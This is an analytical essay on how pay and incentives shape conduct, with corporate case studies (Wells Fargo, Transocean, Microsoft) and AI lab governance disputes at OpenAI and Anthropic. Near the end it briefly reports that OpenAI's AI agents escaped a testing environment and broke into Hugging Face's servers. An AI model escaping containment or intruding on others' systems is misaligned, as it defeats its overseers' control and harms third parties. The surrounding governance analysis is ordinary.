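The people who set executives' pay generally think it affects conduct, but they use it mainly to reward financial results. Edmans, Gosling and Jenter surveyed directors and investors for *CEO Compensation: Evidence from the Field* (2023). Badawi and Bartlett report that 87% of the investors said variable pay was meant to motivate the chief executive to improve long-term shareholder value. Only 53% said it was meant to improve other outcomes, which would include a company's mission.

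The same survey found that directors and investors considered a chief executive's own motivation and reputation more important than incentive pay. About two-thirds of directors also said they would sacrifice some shareholder value to avoid a controversy over pay. To avoid controversy, directors may have added ESG targets when shareholders were asking for them and removed them when the targets became controversial, without expecting them to have much effect.

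Graham, Grennan and colleagues surveyed 1,348 executives at North American firms for *Corporate Culture: Evidence from the Field* (2022). Of the executives, 92% believed that improving their firm's culture would raise the firm's value, but only 16% thought the culture was where it should be. Graham and colleagues argue that stated values have an effect only when everyday norms and formal arrangements, including pay, support them. On this view, a charter will mostly fail if promotions reward behavior that conflicts with it, much as Kerr's 1975 argument would predict.

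These surveys all rely on what people say about themselves or their own companies. Directors have reason to present their pay decisions as sensible, and executives who agree to answer questions about culture probably care about it more than most. Employees have less to defend, but they will answer honestly only if they're confident that nobody can identify them.

An AI lab could learn a lot from anonymous staff surveys, which the European code of practice treats as a sign of a healthy risk culture. The survey should ask whether an engineer who delayed a launch over a safety problem would be more or less likely to get promoted, and whether the respondent has seen this happen. Asking whether staff support the mission would be close to useless, because nearly everyone would say yes. The survey should also ask how much equity people hold, since those with the most to lose from a delay may answer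 differently. It should include former employees, because people who thought the charter was empty may already have left. An outside body would need to run the survey and publish the results, or staff might reasonably treat it as another test of their adherence.

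## Cases from other firms: Wells Fargo, Transocean, Microsoft and Novo Nordisk

Wells Fargo's employee surveys produced good results for years while branch staff were opening accounts that customers had never asked for. John Stumpf, the chief executive, relied on those results when he heard about misconduct in the branches, according to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

The bank's independent directors produced the report with a law firm, which did 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. No survey or pay database offers that much detail. But many firms set sales targets and never have a scandal, so the Wells Fargo case can't show how often targets corrupt staff. It can disprove a general claim, such as that a well-known statement of values is enough to keep staff honest. Comparing regions or months within the firm also gives some evidence about causes.

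### Wells Fargo's values and its sales targets

In its Vision & Values booklet, Wells Fargo told employees that it wanted people who lived by its values more than people who had memorised them. Its retail division, the Community Bank, had annual sales plans that set how many products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, each region had to sell. The targets generally rose every year. Managers called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Employees' bonuses and chances of promotion depended on how well they met their own targets, and they could check their scores every day.

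Regulators estimated in 2016 that Wells Fargo staff might have opened about 2 million accounts without permission. The bank raised the estimate to about 3.5 million a year later, after reviewing accounts from more years. It dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016.

The closest thing to an experiment is Jump into January, a campaign in which Wells Fargo raised its daily sales targets every January from 2003. Managers encouraged staff to list friends and relatives as prospects. In Los Angeles, district managers wore costumes and made branch managers run past them to a whiteboard to report their sales.

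Customers who want an account usually put money in it, so the share of new accounts with a real deposit is a rough measure of honest selling. In every year from 2008, that share was lower in January than the average for other months. The staff were much the same as in December, so January's higher targets probably explain most of the drop. Some employees also held back December sales to count them in January, but if those accounts were genuine, they should have raised the January share.

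The longer trend supports the same conclusion. The share of new accounts with a deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while targets became harder to meet. It passed 95% by 2016, after the bank had slowed the growth of its targets. The bank also began to police sales more closely from 2013, so the change in targets may not explain the whole increase.

It is less clear that bonuses caused the misconduct. Pressure from managers was the reason employees gave most often for cheating, although the directors found that bonuses contributed by giving too much weight to sales. Some managers phoned their staff several times a day about sales, and many employees thought they could lose their job for missing a target. The sales model covered the whole division, but the problems were worst in places such as Los Angeles and Arizona, where managers applied the most pressure. A lab that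 cut its output bonuses could still have this problem if its managers punished people for missing launch dates.

The risk managers who should have warned the directors were in a weak position because those in each division answered mainly to the head of the business they were checking. The Community Bank's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and its risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board. A presentation to directors in May 2015 mentioned 230 dismissals but left out the division's total, which was 1,327 for 2014 alone.

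After the settlements, Wells Fargo abolished product sales targets in its branches and based bonuses on customer service. It also moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to a central department. The board took more than $180 million from executives. Stumpf gave up about $41 million of unvested equity and had to return $28 million that the bank had already paid him. Tolstedt lost $19 million of unvested equity and options worth about $47 million.

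Most of the money the board listed was pay the executives had not yet received, which is much easier to cancel than to recover. But the board acted only after the scandal became public, so an executive in 2012 might reasonably have thought the chance of losing anything was small.

The directors were also judging events in which they had a part. They said they learned of the 5,300 dismissals only in September 2016, a statement that *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) criticises as self-serving. Their report also lacks Tolstedt's account because she refused to be interviewed. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination.

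### Transocean's best year for safety

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 while working for BP. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. Transocean's *Proxy Statement* (2011) described 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

Transocean's stated aim was "an incident-free workplace—all the time, everywhere", and a quarter of its executives' annual bonus depended on safety. Half of that quarter depended on the number of recordable injuries (those needing more than minor first aid) per 200,000 hours worked. The other half depended on a severity score, which gave each incident points for how bad it could have been.

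| | Target | 2010 result | Payout by the formula | Payout after the board's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Severity score | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Safety part of the bonus | | | 115% | 67.4% |

Transocean's formula gave executives more than their full safety bonus in the year of the explosion because deaths hardly affected the result. Staff worked about 40.4 million hours in 2010, so an injury rate of 0.74 means about 150 recordable injuries. Each death counted as one recordable injury, the same as a cut that needed stitches.

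The severity score gave 30 points for a death and 1 for an injury that needed minor first aid. Incidents across the company totaled 7,133 points that year, and nine deaths accounted for 270 of them, or less than 4%. Transocean would still have met its severity target if about 18 more employees had died. The managers responsible for the rig where an incident happened assigned the points, subject to company review.

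The board's pay committee could overrule the formula. According to Fortune (2011), it had cancelled executives' entire bonus for 2009 after four workers died in separate accidents, partly to strengthen the incentive to prevent deaths. For 2010 it cancelled only the injury-rate half of the safety payment. Executives received 44.8% of their target bonus, with about 17 percentage points coming from safety and about 28 from introducing a new software system. The adjustment cost the chief executive, Steven Newman, about $100,000. His long-term award that year had a target value of $5.4 million.

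The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected to the "best year" claim. Transocean (2011) proposed replacing it with a statement that both safety measures had fallen. The SEC then asked for earlier years' figures, and in November Transocean (2011) agreed to further changes. The injury rate had fallen from 0.86 in 2008 to 0.77 in 2009 and 0.74 in 2010, while deaths had risen from two to four to nine.

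Gloves and handrails reduce injuries from slips, dropped tools and heavy lifting, but they do nothing to prevent a blowout, which depends on things like well pressure and cement. On the day of the explosion, BP and Transocean managers were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost working time. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker, which investigated BP's refineries after an explosion killed 15 people in Texas in 2005, had already found that the company wrongly took falling injury rates as a sign that its plants were safe.

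Paying executives for years without disasters would not work well either. If each of 130 rigs has a one in 1,000 chance of a blowout in a year, the company has an 88% chance of a year without one. If careless maintenance doubled each rig's risk, that chance would still be 77%, so executives would usually collect the bonus. For the same reason, an AI lab that paid for a year without a serious incident would learn little about its safety.

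Injury-based bonuses can also discourage people from reporting injuries. In the clearest example, Walter Cardin, a contractor's safety manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants, concealed more than 80 injuries, including broken bones, which helped the contractor collect about $2.5 million in safety bonuses. A court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2013.

In 1999 Pransky and colleagues described an industrial workplace whose managers wanted to reach zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but more than 85% had work-related symptoms and 30% had lost time or had to restrict their duties. Not every symptom is reportable, and workers also feared reprisals, so incentives can't explain the whole gap. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research in 2012, it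 found only two studies that tested whether safety incentive schemes affect reporting, and neither found a link. Experts it consulted still thought that schemes rewarding low injury rates could discourage reporting. These schemes probably suppress some reports, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

For 2011, Transocean kept the weights in its executive bonuses at 25% for safety and 50% for cash flow. SkyTruth's *Transocean* (2011) urged the executives to donate their bonuses to people affected by the spill. The executives later gave the safety part to a fund for the victims' families.

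### Microsoft puts security in everyone's review

Microsoft's 2024 security policy is closer to OpenAI's ladder than either of these schemes is, because it applied to every employee's performance review. Chinese hackers had broken into US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems in 2023, and Russian state hackers attacked the company's own email. A US government review board, quoted in Quartz, blamed a "corporate culture that deprioritized enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management".

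In *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised to tie part of senior leaders' pay to progress towards security milestones. A memo that summer extended the policy to all staff. Neowin's *Microsoft makes security a Core Priority and part of employee performance reviews* reports that security would affect bonuses and salary increases, and that employees facing a trade-off should put security first. TechSpot reports that it would also affect promotions.

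The executives' bonus formula gave security a small weight. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual part of each senior leader's bonus. That part was about 30% of the cash bonus, and financial results determined the rest, so about 10% of the cash bonus depended on security. Nadella's target bonus works out to $7.5 million, so about $750,000 of it depended on security, which was less than 1% of his total pay in 2025.

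| Fiscal year | Nadella's cash bonus | Nadella's total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.2 million | $79.1 million |
| 2025 | $9.56 million | $96.4 million |
| 2026 | $10.3 million | $90.6 million |

Nadella's 2024 bonus was low because he asked for a cut to reflect his personal accountability for security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The board halved the bonus. His total pay still rose by more than $30 million that year because most of it was stock (Fortune, 2024).

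In fiscal 2025 security counted towards Microsoft executives' pay for the first time. GeekWire (2025) reports that Nadella scored 151.67% of target on the operational part, which included security, and 117% on the financial part. Weeks after the fiscal year ended, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not properly fixed. One incident doesn't prove that the score was too generous, since Microsoft may have prevented many other attacks, but shareholders had no way to check whether it was.

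Nadella's pay fell about 6%, according to Microsoft's 2026 proxy statement. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a 5% fall in revenue from Xbox content held down his cash bonus. The bonus still came to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, so the drop in total pay came from smaller stock awards.

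Microsoft did do more about security after the memo. In September 2024 it said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the problem. But executives can simply order engineers to work on something, so the change doesn't show that the bonus or the reviews had any effect. In June 2024 Microsoft also postponed Recall, a feature that regularly saved pictures of the user's screen, after outside researchers showed that attackers could read the stored data. That decision put security ahead of a product launch, but it came before the new bonus weights took effect in July, and public criticism explains it better than pay does.

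Microsoft also has commercial reasons to care about security, since governments and large companies may leave if they don't trust it. But a lab's charter may require things that customers don't want.

In November 2026, Microsoft's Azure cloud division announced larger stock awards for its best performers and tougher treatment of weak ones, according to Business Today's *Bigger rewards, tougher reviews*. In the two-task example, a larger reward for output reduces the effect of a mission grade unless the grade's value rises too. Whether the larger awards have this effect at Azure will depend on how much security counts when managers choose the best performers.

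### Novo Nordisk's visiting reviewers

Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has tried checking conduct without tying pay to it. Its principles, called the Novo Nordisk Way, apply to all employees. From the late 1990s it sent a small team of experienced employees, called facilitators, to visit its units around the world. They read a unit's documents and interviewed its staff to see whether daily work matched the principles. They agreed corrections and deadlines with the unit's manager and later checked that the manager had made the corrections. Top management and the board received a summary of the findings from across the company.

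This arrangement avoids some of the problems with graded adherence. A facilitator doesn't decide anyone's raise, so employees have less reason to say what the facilitator wants to hear. The facilitator also works outside the unit and has less reason to favour its manager. But a bad visit could still hurt a manager's career, and the facilitators worked for the executives whose strategy they might need to criticise. They were probably less likely to notice head office ignoring its own principles than a branch ignoring head office.

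Novo Nordisk's record is mixed. In 2017 it agreed to pay about $58 million to settle US allegations that its sales representatives had played down the cancer warning on a diabetes drug. In 2023 Britain's pharmaceutical industry association suspended it for two years for sponsoring weight management courses for health professionals without making its involvement clear. Novo Nordisk reported that a separate internal audit team carried out 40 business ethics reviews that year and that 99% of employees completed their ethics training, but these figures measure activity and are weak evidence of how employees behaved.

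The reviewers may have prevented other trouble that never became public, which is the usual difficulty in judging an audit. Novo Nordisk also differs from most companies in ways that could explain good conduct. A foundation controls most of its votes, so its managers have less to fear from impatient investors, and the company has tied part of its executives' pay to non-financial targets.

### Bankers' pay after 2008

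Wells Fargo could cancel so much pay because its executives hadn't yet received it. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to make deferred pay normal in banking. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from large economies, published pay standards in 2009. It asked banks to defer around 40% to 60% of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years, and to pay about half of those staff's bonuses in shares. It also asked banks to set risk and control staff's pay independently of the businesses those staff oversee.

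Britain adopted some of the strictest rules. From 2016 it required senior managers to wait up to seven years for deferred bonuses, and it let banks reclaim a bonus for seven to ten years after awarding it. Suppose a bank awards a manager a £1 million bonus and defers £600,000 of it in five equal parts that vest after years three to seven. If the bank discovers misconduct midway through the fifth year, it can cancel the £360,000 it has not yet paid. It has to recover the £640,000 it has already paid from the manager, who may have spent it or may fight the claim in court.

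Deferral can weaken the incentives it is meant to improve. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Cole, Kanz and Klapper had Indian loan officers assess real loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers who earned money for good loans and lost it for bad ones examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. Delaying the payment by three months removed much of the benefit. A bonus for protecting a lab's mission could also lose force if staff had to wait years for it. Deferral suits penalties better, because the firm needs something to take away when harm appears later.

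Clawbacks may also shift misconduct into forms they don't cover. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. Managers relied less on questionable accounting, but they did more to raise short-term profits by means the clawbacks didn't cover, such as cutting research spending.

The European Union went further and capped most bankers' bonuses at one year's salary, or two if shareholders agreed. *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, by Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, found that banks raised fixed pay to make up for the cap, and found no reduction in risk-taking. This evidence is suggestive, since European banks changed in many other ways during those years. Britain abolished its cap in 2023 and shortened the deferral period for senior managers to four years in 2025, partly to help its banks compete for staff.

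The evidence for strong, independent risk staff is more encouraging. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. This could be a selection effect, since careful banks may also pay their risk officers well. But the finding fits the Wells Fargo case, where the chief risk officer could only try to persuade Tolstedt.

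However, the pay standards did not make risk staff fully independent. Their bonuses could still include the bank's shares, so they could lose money by stopping a profitable trade. Safety reviewers who hold equity in their lab are in a similar position.

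## What happened in AI labs when mission and money pulled apart

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Most of the people who signed owned part of the company, unlike most of the directors who removed Altman.

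### A share sale and a staff letter

OpenAI's charter contains nothing about who should run the company. The 2019 agreements were more relevant, because everyone with a stake had accepted that the mission came first and that they might lose all their money, and the board had the power to put the mission first. When the directors fired Altman, they said he had not been consistently candid with them. Transformer describes an allegation that he led one director to believe, falsely, that another wanted a third removed from the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, in the Harvard Law Review, reports that a former director later said the aim of the firing was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

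OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been arranging to buy some of the employees' equity, but after Altman was fired, the investors began pulling out and considered valuing it at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman had returned, at a valuation of at least $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. A stake worth $1 million at the earlier price was now worth about $2.8 million. Leaving would also have been fairly safe, because Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees.

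But the staff also had a reason to sign that was unrelated to money, since nobody had shown them a breach of the charter. The signatories complained that the board had given them no written evidence for its allegations. Emmett Shear, the directors' choice as interim chief executive, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Someone who cared only about the mission could have concluded that the directors were about to destroy the company for no good reason and leave the field to less careful rivals. An investigation later found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", though the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

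The threat to join Microsoft fits this reading less well, because carrying it out would have moved OpenAI's researchers to a company with no charter or nonprofit board. But the staff may have expected the threat to work without anyone having to move.

A few people with safety or policy jobs appear not to have signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike, although Leike did call on the board to resign. They presumably held equity too, so money did not determine everyone's choice. All four had left by the following May, though OpenAI reportedly fired one of them for leaking. This is what we would expect if people who believe in a firm's mission leave when they think the firm has abandoned it.

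Money, loyalty to Altman and the lack of evidence all gave staff reasons to sign, so it's unclear from the letter which mattered most. The letter does show that legal authority gave the board little power once nearly all the staff could credibly threaten to leave together.

### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to lose their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers $110 for shares that trade at $100 and plans to raise profits by polluting a river. A shareholder with 1,000 shares gains $10,000 by selling. They would give up $50,000 to save the river if the decision were theirs alone, but the chance that their shares settle the outcome may be one in 10,000. Refusing to sell is then worth only $5 to them, so they sell, and so does nearly everyone else. Managers who foresee this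 may pollute the river themselves to keep the share price too high for a bidder to make an attractive offer.

Hart and Zingales suggest that founders protect the mission by taking power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two labs restricted the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary investors but gave large stakes to staff and to technology companies such as Microsoft, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want a higher valuation as much as shareholders do, and they can cripple a lab by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

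On this account, Microsoft's job offers worked rather like a takeover bid, but for OpenAI's staff instead of its shares. Each employee's signature on the letter made little difference to the outcome, just as one shareholder's refusal to sell would make little difference to a takeover. Anyone who refused to sign also stood out from nearly all their colleagues.

The chapter describes its reconstruction as speculative, and its argument does not easily explain Altman's conduct. He led OpenAI's commercial expansion while owning no equity in it, and his 2024 salary was $76,001, according to Fore. Ambition, or a sincere belief that the mission needed more capital, may explain his conduct better than a financial stake would. The removal of the profit caps in 2025 fits the argument better, since staff and investors gained from it.

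Startups give staff equity largely because they can't afford to compete for talent in cash. One remedy in the chapter is to raise the cash by issuing unusual bonds. One kind need not be repaid if the company meets its social goals. Another pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing owners would then lose money if the company abandoned its mission. But OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or roughly $6 billion in total, and few investors would lend that much every year on such terms.

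The chapter also considers grants that deliver more shares after three years if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. It recommends that an outside referee, modelled on Anthropic's trust, measure the result, because a board that had drifted from the mission could adjust the measure to suit itself. Three years may be too short because some harms would appear much later, but longer vesting would put off recruits.

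### Equity as a reason to keep quiet

Anthropic and OpenAI have not reported any grants of that kind, but OpenAI once attached a condition to equity that worked against the mission. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to accept nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or risk losing their vested equity. The Hindu's *OpenAI's Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* reports that Altman admitted the provision had existed but said he had not known about it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was correcting the paperwork.

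OpenAI had expected its most senior staff to hold others to the charter. Former employees are well placed to do the same, because they know how the company works and no longer depend on it for a promotion. For someone with $2 million of vested equity, the exit terms raised the potential cost of public criticism from almost nothing to as much as $2 million. The threat could deter people without OpenAI ever carrying it out, as long as they believed it. OpenAI cancelled no equity, but this is weak evidence that the terms did no harm, because nobody can count the people who had something to say and kept quiet.

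Part of this has an innocent explanation, since many companies ask departing staff not to disparage them, usually in exchange for severance pay, and a lab has trade secrets to protect. Using equity that people had already earned as leverage was much more unusual, and Altman did not defend it.

Kokotajlo refused the terms. He wrote that he had resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and that he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. By his account, the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, so he kept it, but he had expected to lose it when he refused.

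This is the clearest case of an AI lab employee accepting a very large personal loss for the mission. His own motive was so strong that a bonus for adherence would have made no difference to him. The publicity mattered more, since OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the Vox report, after apparently using them for years.

### Bidding for researchers

Labs have since raised the sums at stake. Fore reports that stock pay equaled nearly half of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, and that the average award, adjusted for inflation, was about six times what Google's staff received before the company went public. In August 2025 OpenAI also gave about a thousand researchers and engineers special bonuses, reportedly worth from several hundred thousand to several million dollars each and paid over two years. The only reported condition was that staff stay at the company.

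OpenAI's decision to drop its one-year vesting cliff may have unintentionally helped the mission by making it easier for employees to resign in protest. A new engineer whose $6 million grant vests evenly over four years would now keep about $750,000 after resigning at six months, instead of nothing. The $5.25 million they would give up is still a strong reason to stay.

In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly approached several Anthropic employees with offers worth tens of millions of dollars. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* describes an internal message in which Amodei refused to match these offers, because large counter-offers to a few individuals would be unfair to everyone else and damage the company's culture. Many of the staff reportedly stayed.

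The best retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which tracks careers in a database of 650 million professionals. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The hiring figures in the last column come from a later SignalFire analysis, which OODA Loop reported.

| Company | Hires still there two years later | Engineers hired for each one lost |
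|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

Fortune (2025) reports that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If these ratios compare the number of people who moved, they partly reflect the companies' sizes. For example, if OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, an eight-to-one ratio would mean that each OpenAI engineer was a little under three times as likely to switch as each Anthropic engineer.

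The retention figures are poor evidence that Anthropic's mission keeps its staff there. OpenAI also has a charter and kept far fewer people, while DeepMind, which belongs to Google, came within two points of Anthropic. SignalFire published the figures in May 2025, before Meta's largest offers, so they can't show how staff responded to those. People who joined Anthropic early also had a strong financial reason to stay. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) puts the paper value of $100,000 of Anthropic shares from 2023 at about $23 million by August 2026, ignoring dilution and limits on selling.

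Refusing Meta may have paid well too. Anthropic was worth about $170 billion in the summer of 2025 and close to $1 trillion a year later, so a $5 million stake would have grown to about $29 million before dilution. The staff couldn't have known this, but they could reasonably have hoped for a similar gain. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that researchers also choose labs for computing power, influence over what the lab builds and freedom to follow their own approach.

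Amodei has expressed concern that new hires are coming for the money, according to a source who spoke to Axios. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee in November had been there for about nine months. If so, half of the staff in November had joined after about February 2026, when the company was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The early figures on people who joined a small startup for its mission may not apply to these employees.

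Anthropic tries to screen for motivation in a culture interview. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The right answer is easy to guess, and giving it requires no sacrifice. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and those who are there for the money have the most reason to rehearse. An anonymous applicant who admitted to disliking the idea wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer", so the question may sometimes reject honest people in favor of those who are better at pretending.

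Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay is probably a better screen, at least for applicants who have higher offers elsewhere.

### Closed teams and dismissed researchers

Labs also show what they value by how they treat the staff who work directly on the mission. In 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, to work on keeping future AI systems under human control, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said his group had been "struggling for compute" while safety took "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Computing power is scarce and expensive, so whether a lab keeps a promise to share it is better evidence of its priorities than a statement of values. Leike's account suggests that OpenAI did not keep its promise.

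The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024 when its leader resigned. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a third group, the mission alignment team, after 16 months, according to TNW. OpenAI called the move a routine reorganisation. Panda (2026) reports in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* that the team had only six or seven people besides its leader, Achiam, who became the company's "chief futurist".

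Accounts differ on what OpenAI's mission alignment team did. Panda says it worked to keep the company's models safe and aligned with human values. The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission. If the spokesperson is right, nobody on the team could stop a launch, and outsiders can learn little from its closure about whether the mission still constrained the company.

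The reported changes to the Preparedness team could matter more, because it assessed whether models might cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for areas such as cybersecurity and biology all reported to its head of safety. OpenAI's assessors would be in as weak a position as Wells Fargo's risk managers were if the head of safety could not overrule the people who want to launch.

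The most serious dispute began in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its records of the attack. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, both on OpenAI's safety staff, worked on the investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. Their colleague Jasmine Wang, also on the safety staff, had helped to popularise "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up.

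On 1 September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation.

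| | The reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove the access, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes both sides' statements). The company told the Journal that it had no objection to Wang's access itself and that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety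 researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders described a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. They did not say what the breach was, explaining that OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private.

OpenAI's charter can support either side. The company promises in it to cooperate actively with other research and policy institutions, which is roughly what Korbak and Balesni were doing. But OpenAI also says there that it expects security concerns to limit what it publishes, and a lab would want to keep the design of a new model secret. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission" and within the working norms of the time.

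Some facts count against the idea that OpenAI was punishing criticism. Korbak had publicly said that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. OpenAI also agreed with the letter's recommendations. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut METR off, but in November it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of stricter safety measures at the same time, and they say it never gave them a written explanation. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the undisclosed breach was.

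The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. If an employee with $4.5 million of unvested stock now thinks that working closely with outside safety groups adds a 5% chance of dismissal, they face an expected loss of $225,000 from that work, which is probably far more than they could earn from any charter grade. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders. That fear gives employees who already hesitate to contradict their manager another reason to keep quiet.

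The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody has to guess. This seems more useful than further assurances. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have expressed support for open discussion whether or not it meant it. Clear written rules would let employees judge their own risk without trusting the company's account of the dismissals.

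### Anthropic's pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause training more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. It dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, nine months before its listing. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

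Amoral drift is an obvious explanation. Exame reports that the stakes of staff who joined as recently as late 2025 had grown fivefold by August 2026, and a pause could have wiped out much of that gain. Investors about to buy shares would also have disliked a promise to stop. Anthropic could change the policy on its own, so the commitment was always a weak signal, much like OpenAI's profit caps.

But a person with no shares could believe Anthropic's reason. OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2018 charter, when the sums were far smaller, saying it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turned out. If competition is the main obstacle to pausing, changing how one lab pays its staff would do little, because a pause would still give a competitor the lead.

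Lab staff would react differently to an industry-wide slowdown under the two explanations. Those who mainly wanted to protect their equity would oppose it, since it would probably lower the value of every lab, while those who mainly feared losing to rivals would welcome it. In the summer of 2026, Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading labs. In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the risk of human extinction, Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing.

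This is evidence for the competition explanation, but it is limited. A signature or an endorsement requires little sacrifice until a government is ready to act on it. Most staff did not sign, perhaps because they disagreed, had not heard of the petition or worried about their jobs. Still, more than a thousand people signed a petition for something that would probably have made them poorer, which a theory based only on equity would not predict.

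Anthropic has also made choices that seemed to cost it money. It lost government contracts after refusing to let the US military use its technology without restrictions, and it limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Mills notes that nobody can tell whether these decisions reduced revenue overall. After the dispute with the military, Anthropic's Claude app reached first place in the US app store. Because customers may reward caution, neither case shows how Anthropic would behave if caution only lost it money.

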